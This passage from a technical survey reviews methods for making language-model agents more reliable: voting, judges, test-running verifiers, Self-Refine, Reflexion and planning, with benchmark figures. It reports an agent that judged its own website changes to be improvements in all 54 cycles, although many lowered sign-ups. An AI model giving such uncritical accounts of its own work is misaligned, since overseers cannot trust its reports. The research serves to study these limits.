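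Repeated samples from one model tend to make correlated errors, mainly because they share the same task. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time on four fifths of its tasks and 30% of the time on the rest, which averages to 70%. A majority vote of five samples then succeeds about 79% of the time, compared with 84% if the votes were independent and each 70% accurate. Even an unlimited number of samples gets only 80%, because the majority is then always wrong on the hard fifth of tasks.

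Correlation alone doesn't create a floor. If the agent were right 60% of the time on half of its tasks and 80% of the time on the other half, its votes would be correlated, but with enough votes the majority would be right on every task.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how correlated models' votes are. They had 28 language models approve or reject factual claims, maths solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. Each model judged every item four times, three with random sampling, producing 174,384 votes.

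Their measure is the correlation between hidden scores that they assume lie behind the votes, so it isn't the same as r above. Between repeated samples of one model it had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and taking the majority of three samples barely reduced the errors. Between models from different families it averaged about 0.6. In their formula, the error rate of an unlimited majority is

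Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where p is a single voter's accuracy, ρ the correlation and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the error falls from 20% to about 14% and stays there.

These were single yes-or-no judgements. Long agent runs have more chances to diverge, so their results may vary more than repeated samples of one judgement.

Li and Hai also found that a simple majority is often the wrong threshold. Wrongly deleting a customer's data is worse than wrongly keeping it, so a vote on deletion might require four votes out of five. Across a range of relative severities for the two kinds of error, choosing the threshold to suit the severity and the models' error patterns reduced the average loss by 15.7% compared with a simple majority. Most of that gain came from accounting for severity, and the rest from modelling correlations between the models' errors.

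### Soft Self-Consistency

Vote splitting is a serious problem in practice. In *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) had a model write Bash commands, which are text commands for controlling a Linux computer. When they sampled five commands, there was no single majority choice 86% of the time. One reason is that commands written differently can do the same thing, such as "ls -ltr" and "ls -trl".

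Soft Self-Consistency scores each sample instead of counting votes, and chooses the one with the highest score. The score is based on the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens (pieces of text) in the action. It is the average probability for Bash and ALFWorld and the lowest for WebShop, where one unlikely token is therefore enough to give a sample a low score.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues compared the two methods with CodeLlama-34B, an open model for writing code. What the model sampled depended on the environment:

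- On Bash, it wrote ten commands and the program executed one of them.
- On WebShop, it made ten searches for a product. The vote chose a product, and one further run selected options such as the colour and bought it.
- On ALFWorld, it proposed ten actions at every step of the game.

| Success rate (%) | Samples | Bash | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decoding | 1 | 27.1 ± 1.7 | 16.0 ± 4.0 | 18.7 ± 2.1 |
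| Voting | 10 | 28.7 ± 3.1 | 18.0 ± 5.3 | 20.5 ± 2.9 |
| Soft Self-Consistency | 5 | 28.2 ± 3.7 | 24.0 ± 2.0 | 22.7 ± 2.5 |
| Soft Self-Consistency | 10 | 30.0 ± 2.4 | 24.6 ± 4.2 | 25.2 ± 3.2 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over three repeats. Voting gained about two points in each environment, too little to distinguish from chance. On WebShop's 50 requests, that gain is one request. Soft Self-Consistency with ten samples scored highest in every environment, but its lead over voting is also small compared with the variation between repeats, especially on Bash.

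The WebShop comparison is also uneven. Soft Self-Consistency scored complete purchases, including options such as colour, whereas the vote covered only the product. In one example, a customer wanted natural-looking hair extensions. The vote selected a suitable product, but the final run could leave the colour at its default, pink, while Soft Self-Consistency could choose a run that had selected brown. Some of Soft Self-Consistency's 6.6-point lead may therefore come from having more attempts at choosing the options.

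Probabilities did so badly on GSM8K in 2022 when used without votes that it is surprising they helped at all. One likely reason is that maths answers repeat, so votes are informative. When nearly every Bash command is different, few votes agree, and even a weak signal helps. The probabilities also covered the whole chain of reasoning on GSM8K, but only the actions in ALFWorld.

Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities. Wang, Prasad and colleagues worked around this by using a small CodeLlama model to score GPT-4's outputs. Compared with voting, this raised the success rate by 4 points on WebShop (two requests) and by 1.8 points on Bash. Asking CodeLlama-34B to state its confidence in words worked less well than using its probabilities (27.6% against 30.0% on Bash).

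### Voting and abstaining on HotpotQA

Mehta tested voting over whole runs on HotpotQA, using 8,000 runs from newer models in an environment that the agents read from but did not change. Mehta repeatedly drew a few runs at random from each model's ten runs on a question and compared two ways of using them. One takes the most common answer. The other abstains unless three runs all agree.

| Model | One run (%) | Vote of 3 (%) | Vote of 10 (%) | Accuracy when 3 of 3 agree (%) | Questions answered (%) |
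|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 78.0 | 87.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 83.5 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 64.7 |

Voting over three runs gained 0.1 to 2 points. Abstaining raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but those models then answered 54% to 62% of the questions.

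The two gains aren't directly comparable, because abstaining leaves out the harder questions. Out of 200 questions, a single Claude run gets about 163 right and 37 wrong. With the agreement rule, Claude answers about 124, getting 109 right and 15 wrong. The rule avoids about 22 wrong answers but also loses about 54 right ones.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the costs. Aksu restates a standard rule, which is to answer only if the probability of being right is above

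1 − (cost of abstaining / cost of a wrong answer).

If passing a question to a person costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $25, the accuracy threshold is 80%, which a single Claude run meets on average. At $40 per wrong answer, the threshold rises to 87.5%, and only the agreeing runs meet it. At $100, it is 95%, and neither meets it.

Agreement between runs was at least a better guide to correctness than the models' own confidence. On 100 of the questions, Mehta asked Claude, GPT-5 and Llama to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each run. Mehta scored each measure by how often it rated a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, where guessing gives 0.5. Stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55, and measures of consistency across runs scored between 0.65 and 0.74.

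### Why the vote gained so little

Part of the reason is that when an agent gives the same wrong answer in nearly every run, that answer wins the vote and also passes the agreement test. Raising the agreement requirement to five runs out of five increased Claude's accuracy only from 87.8% to 88.4%. Consistently wrong answers make up a much smaller share of Llama's errors than of Claude's, and Llama gained the most from both methods.

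Some of these answers were right, though, and the scorer rejected them only because their text didn't match, so the limit on what agreement can achieve is a little higher than the scores suggest.

Wording can also affect the vote. Claude's answers matched the answer key exactly only 43.6% of the time, compared with 81.5% under the looser matching that Mehta used for scoring. A vote that counts each wording as a separate answer will split the votes for a correct answer, just as it splits the votes for equivalent Bash commands.

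Mehta contrasts these small gains with the 5 to 17 points that voting gained in 2022 and attributes the difference to the agent setting. An agent that searches for the wrong thing early continues in the wrong direction for the rest of the run, so its errors become systematic.

This is probably only part of the explanation. A wrong early search makes the vote fail only if most runs make the same one, and on half the questions Llama's runs had already taken different actions by step two. The number of samples and the dataset also differ. The large gains in 2022 came from 40 samples, mostly on arithmetic. On HotpotQA without tools, voting over 21 samples raised PaLM's score by just four points in the original ReAct study, and Loo found a gain of 0.4.

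Gemini 3 Pro is the exception among the four models. When three of its runs agreed, they were right 73.4% of the time, hardly more often than a single run. Mehta attributes this to a high rate of consistently wrong answers, but Gemini's rate of 9% is the same as GPT-5's and lower than Claude's.

The data better fit a pattern in which runs take different routes to the same mistake. Gemini gave three matching wrong answers on about 17% of its questions, nearly twice its rate of consistently wrong ones. Many of those matching answers must have come from runs that differed along the way.

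The number of routes predicted errors much better for Gemini. It answered 86.5% of questions correctly when its runs took at most two routes, and 41.2% when they took four or more. So a rule based on matching actions might have worked better for this model than one based on matching answers.

At first, more than 99% of Gemini's runs were identical, because the service did not apply the random-sampling setting until Mehta changed a second setting. Before that change, three matching runs were not a sign of confidence, because they were almost always copies of the same run.

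Mehta also ran the four models on 50 software repair tasks, but measured only how much their behaviour varied and didn't test voting. A plain vote would be hard to use on these tasks because two correct repairs seldom contain exactly the same code.

### Replacing the vote with a judge

A judge, usually another call to a language model, reads the runs and chooses one. It can pick a correct minority answer and compare runs that no vote could match up. Aksu works out how much a check is worth. If a checker accepts correct results with probability β and wrong ones with probability α, then for the results it accepts,

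new odds of being correct = old odds × β/α.

Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, or odds of 7 to 3, and a checker accepts 80% of correct results and 20% of wrong ones. The odds that an accepted result is correct are then 28 to 3, or about 90%, compared with 84% for a majority vote of five independent runs. The agent has to try again whenever the checker rejects its result. A second check multiplies the odds again only if it uses new evidence, so rereading the same record adds little.

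A judge model isn't always better than a vote. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested small Llama and Qwen models on four sets of maths and general knowledge questions, using four systems in which several copies of a model work on a question together. An ordinary judge did slightly worse than voting in three systems and slightly better in the other. A judge that compared the competing arguments only where they diverged did about three points better than voting in all four.

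*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies judging to whole agent runs. The judge reads the task and two runs and scores each run from 1 to 20. Each run's score is the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, whereas an ordinary judge would record only the most likely score. For example, a judge that gives 60% probability to 17 and 40% to 18 produces a score of 17.4. The method repeats this for several criteria, averages the results, and compares the runs in a tournament.

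The finer scores mainly prevent ties, which made up 27% of an ordinary judge's comparisons. In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. The correct run waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs, while the failed run never made that comparison on the real database. Over 100 attempts, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale scored the correct run higher 12 times and gave both runs the same score 88 times. The averaged 20-point scores were higher for the correct run 77 times and for the failed run 23 times.

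On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.1% of single runs. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge to choose among five GPT-5.5 runs raised this to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge chose among three runs, each from a different model, and reached 78.2%. That is 2.1 points above the three models' average but only 1.4 above the best model, Claude Opus 4.5.

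Repeating the scoring had the same limit as adding voters. When Kwok and colleagues increased the repetitions from one to 16, the judge's accuracy at comparing two runs rose from 74.7% to 77.5%, with most of the gain coming early. They explain that repetition averages out random variation in the scores but leaves any consistent bias in place.

### Reading a run or testing its result

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* that finer scores don't solve the main problem, which is that the judge only reads the agent's record. The database case is an example, because the two runs differed in whether anyone had tested the result. The paper's verifier runs its own tests.

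It first replays the commands from each run in a fresh copy of the task's computer to recover the final files. One model call then lists the requirements using only the task description and facts about the starting state, so the agent's account of its work can't weaken them. Other calls propose tests, carry them out and review the evidence. A conventional program turns the outcomes into a verdict, from "verified" down to "refuted", and the run with the best verdict is selected.

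Sun and colleagues tested this on 89 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, using five recorded runs per task that the earlier team had released. The choice of run mattered on only 36 tasks, because on the others the five runs had all passed or all failed.

| Method | Model | Tasks credited, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the record, without token probabilities | GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 |
| Scoring the record, with token probabilities | DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 28 |
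| Running tests | GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 |

The six-task lead over scoring with the same model overstates the difference, because GPT-5.6 Luna doesn't provide token probabilities and the comparison therefore left out the main feature of the July method. Sun and colleagues also point out that 139 of the July method's 180 scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55, but those scores came from the version without token probabilities, and close scores can still be in the right order. The lead over the version with token probabilities is about two tasks, and the two methods used different models in that comparison.

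The scoring rule also favoured the new verifier. When several runs tied for the best verdict, the task counted as a success if any of them had passed. A verifier with only a few possible verdicts is more likely to produce ties, and in real use someone would have to pick one of the tied runs. The result is some evidence for running tests, but it doesn't establish that they beat a good scoring method. Testing also takes tens of minutes per run, compared with seconds for each scored comparison.

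The verifier did better when it gave the agent feedback during a run. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, it raised the number of tasks solved from 63 to 73 out of 87 on Terminal-Bench, and from 37 to 45 out of 50 on software security tasks. Each task had only one run per condition. On Terminal-Bench, the verifier could also send the agent back to work up to three times, so the agent had more chances as well as better information.

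A verifier that runs its own tests can find errors that the benchmark's scorer misses. In one task, the agent had to find a faster way to compute a matrix's largest eigenvalue and the corresponding eigenvector. Its program passed the official tests, which checked correctness on only one matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs before it found a two-by-two matrix, with two enormous entries and two of ordinary size, for which the program broke the task's stated condition.

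But tests are reliable only if the requirements behind them are correct. Of the six tasks the verifier got wrong, two had tests it couldn't run. In two others, it rejected the only successful run because it read an instruction too literally. For example, one task named three Python libraries that a program could use, and the verifier rejected a working program for also importing "sys", a standard part of Python.

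In the remaining two, the verifier accepted a failed run after comparing the result with something the agent had produced. In one of these, a database recovery task, it checked the recovered contents against the agent's own repaired database. Sun and colleagues repeated the check with GPT-5.6 Terra, which had corrected some of Luna's other mistakes, but it also accepted the failed recovery.

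## Self-Refine and Reflexion: revising with and without outside feedback

A vote or a judge can only choose among attempts an agent has already made. Self-Refine and Reflexion use criticism of one attempt to produce a better one, and how well that works depends mostly on where the criticism comes from.

Suppose an agent has written a program with a bug. It can reread the program and rewrite it using only its own judgement, as in basic Self-Refine. It can also get outside feedback by running a test, and use the error message to rewrite the program. Or, once it knows that a whole run has failed, it can start again with a note about what went wrong, as in Reflexion. Researchers call all of these "reflection" or "self-correction", which is one reason their results seem to conflict.

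### The Self-Refine loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, use one model M in three roles, with a different prompt p for each. Given a task x, the model writes a draft,

y_0 = M(p_gen, x).

It then criticises the latest draft,

fb_t = M(p_fb, x, y_t),

and rewrites it with all the earlier drafts and criticisms in view,

y_{t+1} = M(p_refine, x, y_0, fb_0, …, y_t, fb_t).

Self-Refine stops revising when the feedback contains a stop signal, or after four rounds. The worked examples in the feedback prompt teach the model to point to a particular fault and suggest a concrete change. In one case, the model wrote a program that used a loop to add up the numbers from 1 to n. Its feedback was that the loop was slow and the formula n(n + 1)/2 would be better, so it rewrote the program to use the formula.

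Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with three OpenAI models.

| Task (score before → after) | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Making code more readable | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
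| Maths problems | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| Inventing acronyms | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Using up to 30 given concepts in a sentence | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |

The average gain is about 20 points, but the scores don't all measure the same thing. The maths score is the percentage of problems solved. The dialogue scores are the percentages of head-to-head comparisons won by the first and refined replies, so each pair adds up to 100. GPT-4's refined replies won about three times as many comparisons as its first replies.

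The loop did well on tasks where a reader can easily see what is missing, such as a required word. On maths it gained almost nothing, because the model rarely noticed its mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" on 94% of the problems, although it had solved only about 75%, so it must have approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain on maths rose to more than five points.

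Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 cases from the maths and code-speed tasks in which the loop had failed to improve the draft. In 61% of them the feedback suggested an unsuitable fix, and in 33% it misidentified where the error was. Only 6% failed because the model carried out good feedback badly. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, had trouble both giving feedback and using it. It often repeated its draft unchanged even when the researchers supplied the correct feedback.

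### The Reflexion loop

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, move the revision to the gap between runs:

1. An agent, such as a ReAct agent, makes a complete attempt at the task.
2. An evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. The evaluator can be a simple rule, a set of tests or another call to a model.
3. If the attempt failed, a model reads the record of the run and any earlier notes, then writes a new note about what went wrong and what to do differently.
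4. The program resets the environment and starts a new run with the notes in the prompt. It usually keeps only the last one to three notes.

The loop repeats until the evaluator accepts a run or the agent has no tries left. The model doesn't change between tries, so any lessons from a failure have to fit in the notes.

In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp, and both objects were on desk 1. The agent picked up the mug, went to desk 2, tried to use the lamp from there and twice got the reply "Nothing happens". In its note, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. In the next run it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

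This note's diagnosis was wrong. The order didn't matter, since the agent took the mug first again in the successful run. Its real mistake was walking away from the lamp. The useful part of the note was the lamp's location, which was still correct because the reset had put every object back in the same place. Such a note would be less useful in an environment that changes between runs.

### How the agent knew it had failed

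Shinn and colleagues ran GPT-3 on ALFWorld's 134 test games with the original ReAct prompts. With up to 12 runs per game, the Reflexion agent completed 130 games, or 97%. A ReAct agent that also retried after each failure but kept no notes scored about 22 percentage points lower and stopped improving after six or seven runs. Both agents' scores are closer to pass@12 than to a single-run success rate.

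ALFWorld reports when the agent has completed a task but not when it has failed, so the researchers used the game's message to judge success and wrote a rule to decide when to give up. The rule ended a run if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. The researchers also tried a language model as the evaluator, but the agent completed the 130 games in runs that used the rule.

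On HotpotQA, the program checked each answer against the answer key and told the agent whether it matched. The agent retried only the questions it had got wrong. With GPT-4, the ReAct version's accuracy rose from 39% to 51% on 100 questions. Accuracy could not fall, because the agent never reconsidered a correct answer. An agent in real use has no answer key, so it may change correct answers to wrong ones.

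Extra tries alone don't explain the HotpotQA gain, though, because the agents without notes solved none of their failed questions on later tries. When each question came with the relevant text, agents that wrote a note also scored 8 points higher than agents that were only shown their previous attempt.

Programming falls between revision based on the model's own judgement and revision based on outside feedback. A computer ran the tests, but the model wrote them and so decided what the right results should be. Shinn and colleagues removed each part in turn on 50 hard Rust programming problems.

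| GPT-4 on 50 Rust problems | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60 |
| Notes without tests | 52 |
| Tests without notes | 60 |
| Tests and notes | 68 |

Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so this is weak evidence. Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop to 52% to the agent having no tests to tell it when a program already worked, so it kept editing and broke it.

Bad tests can also make the agent stop too early. On MBPP, a set of Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and GPT-4 scored 77.1% with Reflexion and 80.1% without it. On HumanEval, another Python set, only 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong, and Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0%.

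### Why Reflexion failed in WebShop

Reflexion did not do significantly better than ReAct on 100 WebShop requests. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four runs per request because the agent showed no sign of improving and its notes were not helpful.

Reflexion concludes that the method struggles on tasks that need a lot of variety and exploration. In ALFWorld, the observations list the places the agent can go, so it can work through them over several runs. On HotpotQA, a search for a Wikipedia article doesn't have to be very precise. But a shop's search engine often returns poor results for an ambiguous request, and the agent has to try a quite different query to get better ones.

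Another, simpler reason may be that a failed ALFWorld run often uncovers a fact that lets the agent solve the task on the next try, such as where the lamp is, while a failed purchase rules out only one of more than a million products. The shop's reward is also a single number, which doesn't identify the attribute that the agent got wrong.

### Finding an error and fixing it

To revise an answer successfully, a model has to find the error and then fix it. For questions with one right answer, a short calculation shows how the two abilities combine. Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, d the chance that the model changes a wrong answer, f the chance that such a change makes the answer right, and e the chance that the model changes a right answer, which always spoils it. Revision raises accuracy only if

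(1 − p) × d × f > p × e.

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and a third of its changes to wrong answers succeed. To avoid losing accuracy, it must change wrong answers at a rate at least 12 times the rate at which it changes right ones. If it is right 95% of the time, the ratio must be at least 57. Because a strong model has more right answers to spoil, it needs to be much better than a weak one at spotting its own mistakes.

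When reliable outside feedback, such as a test, identifies exactly which answers are wrong, the model can leave the correct ones alone. Then e is zero, and every successful fix is a gain.

### The case against unaided revision

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) called revision without outside feedback "intrinsic self-correction". They found that the models of the time struggled to improve their reasoning this way and sometimes made it worse.

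Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, looked for the cause by replacing the model's own checks with a program that is always right. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds on each of 100 problems from four puzzles. In the Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched. In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to rearrange stacked blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its terms disguised.

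| GPT-4's accuracy (%) | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks and criticises itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program says only right or wrong | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Up to 15 fresh attempts, program checks each | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Vote over 15 attempts | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

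GPT-4 did worse on three of the four puzzles when it checked its own work. In graph colouring, this was because it kept rejecting correct answers. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. It rejected only 15% of correct plans in Blocksworld, the one puzzle on which self-criticism helped.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from making many guesses and having a reliable checker, since fresh attempts without criticism did about as well as attempts with it. That is a fair reading of the results on three puzzles. In Blocksworld, however, GPT-4 reached 87% when the program identified the first error, compared with 68% for fresh attempts. Specific feedback helped there, since the gap is too large to be chance on 100 problems.

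### Second passes by people and models

The GPT-4 results are now old, but *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, July 2026) reached a similar conclusion with other models. People and models did the same task twice. The second time, they saw the question with an earlier answer, which they could keep or change.

The three tasks were to guess a film review's rating from 1 to 10, pick which of four rationales led to a given answer to a maths question, and answer questions about the timing of events.

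To compare tasks with different scores, Tao and colleagues express the change between passes as an information gain in bits. They run each model ten times per pass and estimate how often it gives the right answer. If that probability is p₁ on the first pass and p₂ on the second, the gain is

ΔI = log₂(p₂ / p₁).

A rise in accuracy from 50% to 75% is a gain of 0.58 bits, and a fall from 80% to 76% is a loss of 0.07 bits. For film ratings, Tao and colleagues use half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the first pass's mean squared error to the second's. They acknowledge that the measure restates changes in accuracy or error on a common scale and isn't separate evidence.

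Their main results, in the original units, were as follows.

| First pass → second pass | Film ratings (squared error, lower is better) | Maths rationales (% right) | Timing of events (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
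| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |
| People, on average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |

People improved on all three tasks. Every model got worse at film ratings, and the models hardly changed on the other two tasks. In information terms, the models' gain was close to zero on the maths task and clearly negative on the ratings. The researchers also tested two newer models on the maths task, with five runs each. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

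Tao and colleagues then measured separately how well models find errors and how well they fix them. On the maths task, the models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to find their errors. The calculation above shows why this may not be enough. On film ratings, the ratio was only about 0.9 to 1.6.

To test how well models fix errors, separately from how well they find them, the researchers told each model whether its maths answer was right or wrong, but not what the right answer was. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 37%. GPT-4o fixed 33%, the rate expected from guessing at random among the three remaining options, and Llama and Mistral fixed only 17%. All five models were still 1 to 7 percentage points more accurate than when they revised without this feedback. Much of this gain came from keeping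 right answers unchanged, which the models did at least 97% of the time.

### How far the result reaches

Part of the damage came from the prompt, which presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. This may have encouraged changes. When Tao and colleagues told the models to revise a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and the loss shrank but didn't disappear.

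The human figures may also overstate how much people improve by revising their own answers. In the paper's annotator-agreement statistics, the human second pass combines people who revised their own answers with people who revised someone else's. If the main results do the same, part of the human gain came from a second opinion, which is new information.

The one exception among the models is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 1.8 points more accurate on the timing task when it revised its answer than when it answered again from scratch. This gain is statistically significant, although the paper's text reports no significant gain for any model.

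More important for agents, none of these tasks was interactive. A model could not look anything up, run a test or see what its answer led to. The results therefore apply to an agent that rereads and judges its own plan, but not to one that has just received an error message.

### Revising during a run

*Reflect before Act* (Zeng, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces REBACT, a method that builds revision into every step. The model looks at what the environment has returned so far and decides whether any earlier action was a mistake. In the same reply, it corrects that action if needed and proposes the next one. If there is a correction, the program carries it out instead of the proposed next action. For example, an agent that sees the wrong kind of shoe in its search results can change the search before it buys anything.

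| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, success rate (%) | WebShop | ALFWorld | TextCraft (a crafting game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 29 | 91.8 | 80 |
| REBACT | 61 | 98.5 | 99.5 |

REBACT didn't need to revise often, with corrections making up 8.7% of its model calls in ALFWorld and 22.8% in TextCraft. It also made fewer calls than ReAct in ALFWorld, probably because it wasted fewer steps.

The WebShop gain stands out because Reflexion made no progress there, but Zeng and colleagues did not test Reflexion, and their ReAct baseline looks weak. When Zhou and colleagues tested the same model with ReAct, it completed 71% of 55 WebShop tasks. REBACT's ALFWorld prompt also states rules of the game, such as that the agent can hold only one object, while the baseline used the original ReAct prompt, so some of the improvement may come from better instructions.

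As Zeng and colleagues point out, REBACT can't undo an action such as sending an email, so the agent can only follow up with a correction.

### When the error message is precise

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) tested how well newer models use detailed feedback. The benchmark has 200 tasks that require tools and impose an average of seven types of constraint each. A task might limit the number of tool calls, require the agent to use tools in a certain order or set the length of the final answer. A program checks every step. When the agent breaks a rule, the program sends it a message with a description of the violation and a request for a revision. If the agent calls a tool too early, for instance, the message lists the tools it has to call first.

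Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its violations, no other model reached 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%. The program had already found and described the errors, so the models were failing to fix them.

Ye and colleagues score each task in two ways. The stricter score requires the agent to solve the task without ever breaking a rule, and the looser one allows violations that the agent later corrects.

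| Tasks solved, with reasoning switched on (%) | No violations | Corrected violations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2 | 24.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 34.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.2 | 11.8 |

GPT-5.2 broke fewer rules but was worse at repairing the damage, so which of the two leading models ranks higher depends on whether corrections count. Claude's ability to recover helps when an agent can safely try again, but the stricter column matters more when the first violation already does harm.

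More reasoning raised the correction rate for four of the nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but lowered it for some others. Ye and colleagues suggest that some models used the extra reasoning to commit further to a wrong approach. Every model received the messages, so the study shows how well models use feedback but not how much they would have corrected without it.

### Agents that grade their own progress

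Long-running agents often have to decide for themselves whether their latest change was an improvement. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, studied this problem in a small experiment in July 2026. An agent edited a website to attract more sign-ups. After each change, a simulator counted how many of a fixed group of artificial users signed up. The researchers blocked the agent's access to the simulator.

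They compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. The first relied on the agent's own verdict. The second used a stronger model that read the files, the latest changes and its own past verdicts, and was told to reject a change unless there was evidence for it. The third kept a change only if the simulated sign-ups rose. Each version ran three times for six cycles, starting from an average of 33 sign-ups.

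| Who decides | Accepted changes that brought no gain or a loss | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The sign-up count | 0%, by design | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles of the experiment, so its verdict couldn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. In one of the self-graded runs, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added claims about the site's popularity, an email field and a customer's testimonial. It expected each to help, but sign-ups fell to 91. Across the three self-graded runs, sign-ups ended an average of 19% below their peak.

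The stronger model did better than the agent, but it still accepted harmful changes and rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. It could judge whether a change sounded sensible, but the files didn't show how the simulated users would react. When Park and Choi switched to a task with visible requirements, such as a page of 40 to 80 words and a process with exactly three steps, the same model accepted no useless changes. When the agent judged its own changes on this task, half of those it accepted were still useless.

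In another test, the researchers hid the sign-up figures and told the agent only whether they had kept its change. The final result was 110 sign-ups, compared with 113 when the agent saw the figures. As in most of Stechly and colleagues' puzzles, a reliable check mattered more than detailed feedback.

This is a small pilot with one agent model, and the simulated users follow a formula based on four features of the site. A different formula would change the size of the effect. The formula can also reward the wrong thing. The stronger model once rejected a change that removed a verification step, on the grounds that the extra sign-ups would be unverified. The change raised the sign-up count by seven, so a system that selected changes by the count alone would have kept it.

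## Planning: before acting, during acting and by search

Reflexion helps an agent only after a run has failed, which is too late if the run ended with a wrong purchase or a deleted file. A plan gives the agent a chance to catch a mistake before making it.

Planning takes three main forms. An agent with a fixed plan decides on the steps at the start and keeps to them. An agent that revises its plan changes the remaining steps when an observation shows that they won't work. An agent that searches compares several possible courses of action before it commits to one.

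An agent that has to put clean lettuce on a dining table might plan to start by taking the lettuce from the fridge. If the lettuce is on the countertop, that first step fails, and the agent can look elsewhere only if it can revise its plan.

Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaPlanner*, put the difference formally. Let g be the task, o_1 the first observation, c_t the history at step t and P_t the plan at that step. A fixed plan depends only on g and o_1, so P_t = P_0 throughout the run. An agent that revises its plan draws a new one from

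ρ(P_t | g, c_t, P_{t−1}),

which takes in everything it has observed and the plan it had before.

Planning can help because the next step that looks best may lead to a dead end. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, a January 2026 study, treats step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which judges each action only by how good it looks now. The study tested agents on questions that require following a chain of links between facts. Accuracy fell quickly as the chain grew longer, but more slowly when the agent looked ahead. The agents had full information about the available links, so missing information can't explain the drop.

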